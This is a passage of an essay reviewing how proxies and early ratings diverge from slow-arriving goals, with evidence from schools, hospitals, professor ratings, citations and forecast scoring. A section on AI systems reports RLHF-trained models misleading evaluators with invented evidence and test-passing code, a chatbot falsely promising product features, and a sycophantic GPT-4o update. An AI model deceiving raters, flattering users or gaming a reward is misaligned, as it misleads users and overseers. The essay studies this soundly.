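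Sigerson and colleagues report a hypothetical example about online platforms from a workshop participant. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised use on day seven also tended to raise use on day sixty. A team that wants a good day-seven result could send notifications every seven days. More people would open the app on day seven, but not for the reasons that had kept earlier users coming back until day sixty.

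Manheim suggests making manipulation harder by keeping the metric secret, choosing it at random, or choosing it after the work is done. Each method has drawbacks. People can't learn what an employer wants from a metric they can't see, and secrecy makes a reward look unfair.

A third response is *surrogation*, in which people forget that the measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal. A teacher who has come to think of the test as education may sincerely believe that her pupils have learned the material, unlike one who alters answer sheets knowing that they haven't. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested the effect of pay on surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiment, participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those paid on a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to treat that measure as the strategy itself than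 those paid on several. A short exercise about an imaginary company can't show how long such a belief lasts in a real job. If it does last, removing the bonus won't be enough to return people to the original goal.

### Tests in Chicago and Texas

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who did badly. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched the city's test records from 1993 to 2000 for signs of cheating by teachers. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in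 low-scoring classrooms after the 1996 policy.

The researchers were later able to check their method when Chicago retested about 120 classes under closer supervision in 2002. In the classes they had suspected of cheating, scores fell by more than a grade level on average. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains, which suggests that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

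Most classrooms showed no sign of cheating, but their scores could still overstate what pupils had learned. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that reading and maths results rose sharply after the policy, relative to Chicago's earlier trend and to other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no penalties. Teachers also put less emphasis on science and social studies, which didn't count, and placed more pupils in special education. Older pupils may have learned more, but much of the younger pupils' gain seems to have been specific to one test.

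Neither study followed pupils into adult life, but David Deming and colleagues did so for Texas in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). In the 1990s, Texas rated its high schools partly by the share of pupils who passed state exams, and it raised the required share over time, so the researchers could compare year groups that faced different amounts of pressure in the same school.

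In schools at risk of the lowest rating, the target improved both exam results and long-term outcomes. Pupils from the year groups under pressure were more likely to have completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. But in schools that were trying to reach a higher rating, pupils did no better overall, and those with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools could raise their pass rate more easily by classifying weak pupils as needing special education, so that their results didn't count. The same exam and rating system therefore had opposite effects on weak pupils, depending on how their school responded.

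### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government promised to cut the longest wait for planned hospital treatment from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt this policy. Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) and found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The relative fall appeared in all the waiting-list data they used, though its size varied. In a 2010 follow-up study, they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health.

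Long waits are bad in themselves, so this target was close to the outcome. A target for emergency departments was a harder test, because a doctor can meet a deadline by deciding hastily. It required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the results in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). Many more patients left just before the four-hour mark than a smooth pattern of waits would predict. The researchers estimated that smooth pattern so they could work out how the target changed patients' treatment.

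The researchers estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14 per cent. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more patients to hospital wards, probably in some cases to end the recorded wait. Deaths fell more where waits fell more, so the researchers attribute the reduction to faster care and not to the extra admissions. Their estimates depend on having drawn the smooth pattern correctly, because every hospital in England had the same target and there were none without it for comparison.

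Some providers also manipulated their results. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), describe reports of hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. Gaming of this kind makes the published figures unreliable, but it doesn't show that patients were worse off under the target, and the evidence on outcomes for emergency patients was favourable.

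### Penalties for readmission in the United States

American researchers disagree more about a programme that Congress created in 2010. From October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, cut its payments to hospitals where too many patients returned within 30 days of a stay for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. A patient may return because the hospital sent them home too early or without a proper plan, but a return can also mean that a sick patient got help.

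Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) reported that readmissions for the three conditions fell from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015, while readmissions for other conditions fell from 15.3 to 13.1 per cent. But around the time the programme began, a change in electronic billing let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, which made patients look sicker and hospitals' risk-adjusted results look better. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) calculated that the billing change accounted for about half of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions.

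The more serious dispute is about deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays, divided into successive periods. Before the programme, the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. The rise was 0.49 points after Congress passed the law and 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the rises were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed to be admitted.

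Other results count against that explanation. In the same study, deaths within 45 days of *admission* did not rise significantly above their earlier trend, so hospitals may partly have been discharging dying patients sooner, with some dying after they left instead of in the hospital. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) also found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme, with no change in the trend when it was announced or when it took effect.

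These studies all compare national figures before and after a policy, and small shifts in such figures have many possible causes. Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) instead compares hospitals that stood to lose different amounts. He found that the penalties reduced both readmissions and deaths from heart attacks. About half of the drop in readmissions came from better care, and much of the rest came from hospitals' greater reluctance to readmit returning patients. His design is stronger, but the drop in deaths he found was for heart attacks, where Wadhera and colleagues had not found harm either. It is still unclear whether the penalties increased deaths among patients with heart failure or pneumonia.

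### Funding scientists for longer

If early scores distort work on slow goals, one remedy is to judge people later. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, examines a case of this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. It tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project, and scientists whose early results disappoint may find it hard to renew.

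The institute chooses people who already look exceptional, so in a simple comparison their existing talent would look like an effect of its funding. To account for this, the researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize-winners whose earlier records most resembled those of people the institute would appoint. They also measured how each scientist's output changed over time, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

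By these estimates, appointment to the institute raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The institute's scientists also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. Taking more risks would produce both more highly cited papers and more poor ones.

Weighting can adjust only for what the researchers could see. If the institute's judges used interviews or unpublished work to recognise scientists who were about to make a discovery, the comparison would still overstate the benefit. The institute also offered generous funding and detailed feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. And citations are also a proxy for scientific progress, although a slower one than the preliminary results that a grant committee sees.

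### Is proxy failure inherent?

John and colleagues think that cases like these are examples of the same phenomenon as drug addiction and the peacock's tail. They begin with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money.

On their account, pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever someone or something rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy and there are many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Nobody needs to intend any harm, because selection will favour whatever raises the proxy most easily. They also argue that proxies are almost unavoidable, because goals are hard to observe, the future is hard to predict, and choosing consistently requires ranking the options on one scale.

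The article's subtitle calls proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems", which may suggest a stronger claim than John and colleagues make. They use the term for any divergence between proxy and goal, even one that improves the outcome, whereas Neth reserves it for actual harm. They also say that the pressure toward divergence doesn't always prevail. Competition limits it, for example, because a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt. The theory is therefore hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance which constraints are strong enough to prevent divergence. Otherwise, divergence counts as evidence of the pressure, and its absence as evidence of a constraint. John and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis linking complexity to divergence "remains to be rigorously tested".

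Several commentators, writing alongside the article, blame something other than the proxy. Bruce Burns argues that the bounty might have worked if Hanoi's residents had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of rats, so the remedy may be to bring people's goals closer together rather than to find a better proxy. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blames the goal itself. He says that abstract aims such as justice have no single correct measure, and that the officials in Hanoi were pursuing an impossible plan to recreate France in Asia. Burns's point fits the English emergency departments, where doctors presumably wanted to save lives with or without a target.

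Other critics question what counts as failure. Peter Nonacs, an ecologist, denies that a peahen makes a mistake when she prefers a showy mate to a healthier one, because her sons will inherit the showy tail and attract more mates, giving her more grandchildren. Tuomas Pernu argues more generally that one system's failure is another's success. John and colleagues accept that any claim of failure depends on whose goal one has in mind. In reply to their critics, they also distinguish *closed* proxy failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it a worse proxy, from *open* failure, in which the proxy was poor for other reasons. Relying more on a proxy tends to make a closed failure worse but may help with an open one.

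Keith Harris's commentary on animal signals comes closest to the problem of slow goals. In his framework, a signal can stay reliable if it still takes substantial resources to produce and those who rely on it abandon it quickly once it becomes inflated. Employers and funders can abandon an inflated signal only if they find out that it has stopped working. A company may learn this from its accounts within a year or two, but a school could take twenty years to find out.

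## Do people's ratings at the time agree with how things turn out?

When organisations have no good test, they often ask people for their opinions. Universities survey students at the end of a course, and software companies put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. Ratings can cover things that a test leaves out, such as whether the explanations made sense, but people usually give them before they have experienced the results.

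Students' ratings of their professors are hard to check against what the students later achieve. Most students choose their own professors, so a popular professor may attract stronger students. Students who learned little may also drop the subject, which leaves no later results to compare. Neither problem arises at the US Air Force Academy.

### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. Students can't choose their professors in required courses. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections of each course and otherwise assigns students at random. In introductory calculus, every section follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam at the same time. Each professor marks the same question for every student, so nobody can help her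 own students by marking generously. All students, including humanities majors, must then take several courses that build on calculus, including physics and aeronautics.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' calculus marks and, separately, on the same students' marks in the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus marks improved them by about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly half a percentage point. Professors' effects on later marks varied by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

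Professors who ranked higher for their students' calculus marks tended to rank lower for those students' later marks, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. Higher student ratings of how effectively a professor had helped them learn were associated with better calculus marks (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse later marks (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in the students' ratings and seventh for calculus marks.

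The harm to any one student was small. For each extra point in a professor's average rating, the professor's effect on students' marks in later courses was 0.45 standard deviations lower, measured across professors. One standard deviation changes a student's later marks by only 0.05, so an extra rating point corresponds to a loss of about 0.02.

The negative link between the two effects is also less certain than −0.68 suggests. That figure is the correlation between estimates for individual professors. Carrell and West also estimated the covariance of the two effects directly, which implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a 95 per cent interval that includes every possible correlation. Their findings on ratings and experience are firmer and fit a negative link, although they rely on the same estimates for individual professors. Professors with more than three years' experience scored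 0.79 standard deviations lower than their colleagues on the calculus measure and 0.66 higher on the measure for later courses.

Carrell and West say they "can only speculate" about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered while the others taught more broadly. Students who found calculus easy may have formed poor study habits or expected later courses to be easy too. Or students with disappointing calculus marks may have responded by working harder in later courses. In that case, a professor could raise her students' later marks by teaching calculus badly, so those marks would also be a poor measure of her teaching.

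### Other colleges

At Bocconi University in Milan, teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) report this in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, using students who entered in 1998 and were randomly assigned to classes in their compulsory courses. They measured each teacher by how well the students did in later courses, and the gap between the best and the worst teacher was about 23 per cent of a standard deviation in exam grades. Ratings were better for teachers whose students got high grades in the current course.

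Braga and colleagues explain this by effort. In their model, good teachers make students work hard, and students rate a course partly by how unpleasant it was. Weaker students find the work hardest, so they are most likely to mark down a good teacher. As the model predicts, ratings agreed better with estimated teaching quality in classes with more students who had scored high on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though the form asked about the whole course.

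*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) found a partly different result at the US Naval Academy. It compared each professor's effect on common final exam scores with their effect on overall course grades, which the professor partly controls. A committee marks the exam in calculus, chemistry and physics. Professors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course. But among professors with the same effect on exam scores, those who gave higher course grades harmed their students' later results. Insler and colleagues suspect that easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work it needs.

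The Air Force calculus professors had no such control over grades, so lenient grading can't explain Carrell and West's result. The two studies differ on whether professors who raise scores on a common exam help or harm their students later. They may differ less than they seem to, because Carrell and West's direct estimate was too imprecise to rule out a positive link.

Popularity was misleading in all of the studies. Insler and colleagues matched professors to their scores on RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate a professor's overall quality and the difficulty of the course. Students of professors with higher overall ratings did worse in the next course. Among professors rated equally difficult, though, higher overall ratings went with better later results. The ratings did contain information about teaching, but students' liking for easy courses had hidden it. Difficulty also had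 a positive effect on later results, about four times as large as that of the overall rating.

A university could therefore learn more by asking about difficulty separately. But if it promoted professors for being difficult, some might set pointless work. The ratings also come only from students who chose to visit the website, and these students may have stronger opinions than their classmates.

Other evidence is less worrying about test scores, but not about ratings. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* reports that in online classes an effective instructor raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations in a first mathematics course and by 0.05 in the next one. About a third of the gain carried over, but students' evaluations did not distinguish effective instructors from ineffective ones. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009) found in *Professor Qualities And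 Student Achievement* that evaluations were a better guide to an instructor's influence than rank or salary. Their results concern first-year courses and students' interest in the subject, so they are consistent with Carrell and West's finding that higher ratings accompany better results in the current course.

Marks in the next course are also only a proxy for what students want from a degree. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga and colleagues later matched Bocconi's students to Italian tax records and found that a professor's effect on students' academic results was only mildly correlated with the effect on their earnings.

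### Schoolteachers and adult earnings

Studies that follow schoolchildren into adulthood give more support to early test scores. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked school records to tax records for more than a million American children. They calculated each teacher's *value-added*, which is how much better her pupils score than their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

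In an earlier version of the work, Chetty and colleagues estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better than average for a single year raised pupils' earnings at 28 by about 1 per cent. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would add about $250,000, in present value, to a class's combined lifetime income, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25.

Nobody assigned these children to teachers at random, so Chetty and colleagues checked for bias using the changes that occur when teachers move between classes and schools. Rothstein (2016), in *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced their results with data from North Carolina but found that the check was unreliable there, because teachers' moves coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias in value-added scores was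 10 to 35 per cent of the variance of teachers' real effects. He also found that the long-term results depended on which background factors he controlled for. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that his objections to their methods were invalid.

Even if Rothstein is right about the bias, value-added mostly reflects a teacher's real effect on scores. His criticism weakens the claim about earnings more, since small differences between families that the controls miss could easily produce a 1 per cent difference in income.

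The effect on earnings is also surprising because the gains in scores fade quickly. Carrell and West cite one study in which a fifth of a teacher's effect on scores remained after a year, and another in which half of the effect on mathematics scores remained after one year and none after two. If teachers do raise adult earnings, they probably do so partly through something that later tests don't measure.

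In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), Kirabo Jackson used records of ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina to measure teachers' effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up to the next grade on time. These effects had little correlation with the same teachers' effects on test scores, and they predicted more of the teachers' influence on whether pupils finished high school than their effects on test scores did. Using both measures, he could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-term effects as he could with test scores alone. A school that promoted teachers only on test scores would therefore overlook some of those who help pupils most.

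### A financial course that only seemed to work

Test scores and changes in behaviour can both fail to show whether people make better decisions. An experiment compared two financial education courses using the usual measures, which were scores on a financial literacy test and whether people's choices moved in the recommended direction. The courses did equally well on both, but only one reduced the average size of people's mistakes.

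An invented example shows how this can happen. Ann saves £100 a month and Ben saves £200, and given what each of them wants, both should save £200. If they take a course that explains compound interest, both save £200. If they instead take one that urges everybody to save more, Ann saves £150 and Ben £250. Both courses raise average saving by £50. The first leaves both saving the right amount, but the second leaves each of them £50 away from it, so the average error is the same as before.

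The researchers measured mistakes by offering people the same investment in two forms, one that required them to work out compound interest and one that stated the final amount. People who understood the first form should value both equally, so the gap between their valuations shows how badly they misjudged it. Researchers can calculate this gap without waiting for the participants to retire. However, the measure relies on people choosing well when they can see the final amount, so it wouldn't detect someone who understands compound interest but is too impatient to save.

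### Citations of novel papers

Scientists judge one another's work partly by citing it, and funders often count the citations from a paper's first few years. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tested whether these counts undervalue unusual research. They examined every research article from 2001 in Web of Science, a large database of academic publications.

A paper counted as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if those journals came from more distant areas. For example, the first paper to cite both a journal of insect behaviour and a journal of warehouse logistics would score highly.

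Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the short run, but more likely to be in the top 1 per cent in the long run. Their results were also more variable, and they appeared in less prestigious journals, measured by average citations per article. Their extra citations came from other fields, not their own. A panel of specialists might therefore undervalue such a paper even if it waited years to judge it, because the people who found the work useful were in other fields.

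Reference lists are a rough guide to originality. A mathematician can have a new idea while citing the usual journals, and an author can pad a bibliography with unusual ones. Long-run citations may also reflect a paper's usefulness to many fields more than its correctness. But the study compares early and later citations of the same papers, so it gives good evidence that short-term counts rank novel work lower than long-term counts do. A funder that wants more long-run citations could count them over a longer period, which would delay its decisions, or expect fewer citations from novel papers in their first years.

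### Ratings of AI systems

Researchers can test human judgement of chatbots in more detail because they can train the same model on different kinds of feedback and compare the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using models far weaker than today's.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

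Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent, and their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. The trained model's arguments often relied on cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its programs tended to pass the few simple tests that people can write in ten minutes but fail harder ones.

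In that experiment, the correct answers already existed, and the evaluators lacked only the time to find them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case closer to a slow goal, in which a shopper learns whether a chatbot's advice was good only after acting on it. The chatbot helps the shopper choose among three products. It has a full list of their features, but the shopper has to ask about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it.

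A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution can get a high score if the shopper rates the conversation before buying. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the chatbot on ratings given after a simulated purchase. Another language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the rating. Since the simulated outcome depended on the product's real features, a false promise no longer earned a better score.

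The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots, 100 per version. Participants rated the service straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met their requirements and could keep or return it, and all participants rated the service again. The benefit score was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

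| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. By the second rating, the first chatbot's score had fallen by more than a point. On average, its users would have been better off buying nothing.

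Among people who used the second chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have benefited more. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the first chatbot. Both groups answered the same question on the same scale, but the first chatbot's training had rewarded whatever raised the rating.

The method works well here because the outcome is easy to simulate. A program can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. But simulating how career advice turns out after ten years requires a model of how careers develop. If that model is wrong, the simulated hindsight will be wrong too, much as a surrogate index fails when its old records don't apply to the new treatment.

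OpenAI had this problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

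OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' unease was also a human judgement made at the time, and it proved more accurate than the users' ratings. The testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, whereas users were saying whether they liked an answer. We can't tell from one incident how often such testers are right, and companies seldom publish accounts of releases that worried their testers and then went well.

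Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since looked for a similar pattern in a much larger set of 1.5 million conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In one common pattern, users asked for complete messages to send to a partner and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, which risked distorting a person's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

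The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. Some of these people wrote that they immediately regretted a message or that "it wasn't me". But when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, and most of them expressed no regret.

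The low ratings from people who had acted on advice are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed. People who were pleased with a message they had sent would have been harder to detect. The study also covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and it can't show how they would have rated a more cautious answer. It does show that a company training on these ratings would, on average, reward conversations of a kind it considers risky.

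Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that they describe as trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Selecting answers this way therefore neither reproduced users' apparent preference for disempowering answers nor did much to counter it.

Evidence on long-term effects is still scarce. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible lasting benefit to users' psychological or social health.

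### When an early judgement is informative

Early ratings are most reliable when the rater has already experienced most of the result, as a diner has after a meal. A student at the end of a calculus course knows whether the lectures were clear, but hasn't yet needed calculus to work out the forces on a wing. Asking later may therefore help more than rewording the question. A university could ask students about their calculus professor after they have finished an engineering course that uses calculus.

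People also tend to rate things too low when they are unpleasant now but bring a benefit later. Hard work, blunt advice and a refusal to write somebody's break-up message all feel worse at the time than they may seem a year later. Asking separately about the unpleasantness and the benefit can correct some of the error, as the difficulty scores did at the Naval Academy.

Raters need a way to check the work without relying on whoever produced it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study could learn about the products only from the chatbot they were rating, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators couldn't search a long passage themselves in three minutes. Experience helps if raters have learned how similar cases turned out, but that happens less often with slow goals. Experts who predict distant events have the same difficulty.

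Even with all these advantages, a rating that was informative about last year's professors or chatbots needs to be compared again with later results once people start using it to decide promotions or shape training.

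## How can a forecast be scored before its date arrives?

A forecast names an event and a date, so anyone can eventually check it. Suppose a government closes a fishing ground and asks each biologist on a panel for the probability that the cod will recover by 2050. The government can easily score their answers in 2050, but it has to decide now whose advice to follow.

### The Brier score

The most common score for a probability is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

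Suppose the true chance that the cod recover is 70 per cent, and one of the biologists, Maria, knows this. If she reports f, her expected score is

0.7 × (f − 1)² + 0.3 × f² = (f − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term is never below zero, so her best expected score is 0.21, which she gets by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.6 would give 0.22, and reporting 1 would give 0.30. A scoring rule is *proper* if, as here, no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting anything other than her real belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the mathematics of such rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

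Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, Maria's expected penalty would be 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × f, or 0.7 − 0.4f. She would minimize this penalty by claiming that recovery was certain (f = 1).

Even a proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to avoid hard questions. A perfect forecast of a coin toss has an expected Brier score of 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is 0.16 should expect answering to worsen that average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this for uncertain questions in general. Comparing two people's averages is therefore reliable only if they answered the same questions.

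The larger problem for slow goals is that the Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome, x, is known. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) give the example of forecasting whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They doubt that forecasters would wait that long for payment, or trust the organisers to still be there.

### Scoring against a panel's estimate

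Witkowski and colleagues replace x with an estimate of the probability that is available now. If that estimate varies around an average of m with variance v, Maria's expected penalty for reporting f is

(f − m)² + v

Suppose Maria's forecast is scored by its squared difference from a panel's estimate. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting the average she expects that estimate to take. If this average equals the true probability, the scoring rule is proper, meaning that it rewards honest reports, even though any single estimate may be wrong. But if Maria believes the chance of recovery is 70 per cent and expects the panel's estimate to average 50 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.04 higher if she reports 70 per cent than if she reports 50 per cent.

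In their own test, Witkowski and colleagues made the estimate by taking the forecasters' average and moving it further from 50 per cent. For an average of y, the estimate is y² / (y² + (1 − y)²), so an average of 70 per cent becomes about 84 per cent. They moved it because forecasters who reach similar views from separate evidence have more evidence between them than any one of them has.

They accept that such an estimate will be slightly biased, but argue that forecasters could exploit the bias only if they knew what it was, which is perhaps unlikely. This argument is less convincing for a question about 2050, because a biologist who disagrees with her colleagues usually thinks she knows in which direction they are wrong.

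The test used forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme for US intelligence agencies. With 30 questions, scoring against the panel identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for scoring against real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, scoring against the panel did slightly better, because so few yes-or-no outcomes give a very imprecise measure of skill. All the questions were due to close within ten months, so the test doesn't show how good a panel's estimates are over decades.

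People can also mistake a forecast of what a panel will conclude for a forecast of what will happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that a report on an AI progress survey made this mistake. One question asked respondents to predict what a panel would later conclude, but the report treated their answers as beliefs about progress itself. Someone who expects fast progress but a sceptical panel would give a different forecast for each. The survey team corrected the wording but said its main findings still held.

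### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer her prediction is. If forecasters expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, their best way to predict its median is to do the same.

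Karger and colleagues show how rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could go wrong. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, they win, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer.

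But one conscientious forecaster can be enough to prevent this. If Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the work, and everyone believes that doing the work leads to the same number, then only that number, 500 million, can win. This removes the reward for laziness, but if all the serious models have the same flaw, careful forecasters will still agree on the wrong number and collect the prize. The formal version of the argument rules this out by assuming that each forecaster's evidence is right on average.

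Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has a reason to ignore a fact because the other team doesn't know it. They recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But if each has a 1 per cent chance, the team will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, so the method may still discourage people from using their most unusual knowledge. Karger and colleagues also suggest concealing who is on which team to prevent cheating.

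In a test of the idea, 1,284 people answered ten questions about things such as the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for a good Brier score, some for matching the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters* (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments), and some only through a lottery. Both groups rewarded for their forecasts were more accurate than the lottery group. The two rewarded groups were equally accurate on the main measure, but the Brier group did better on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

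*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this experiment was closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel's forecasts, not each other's. The experiment therefore shows that predicting good forecasters can motivate people to try, but it doesn't show that groups predicting each other avoid easy agreement.

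In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But both teams could read the same published models, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking was right. Later research gives the ranking mixed support.

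The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and 317,000 deaths had been reported that year by late September. Afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their exact belief, although the average difference was only 15 per cent.

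### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) designed a score that doesn't favour the majority. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

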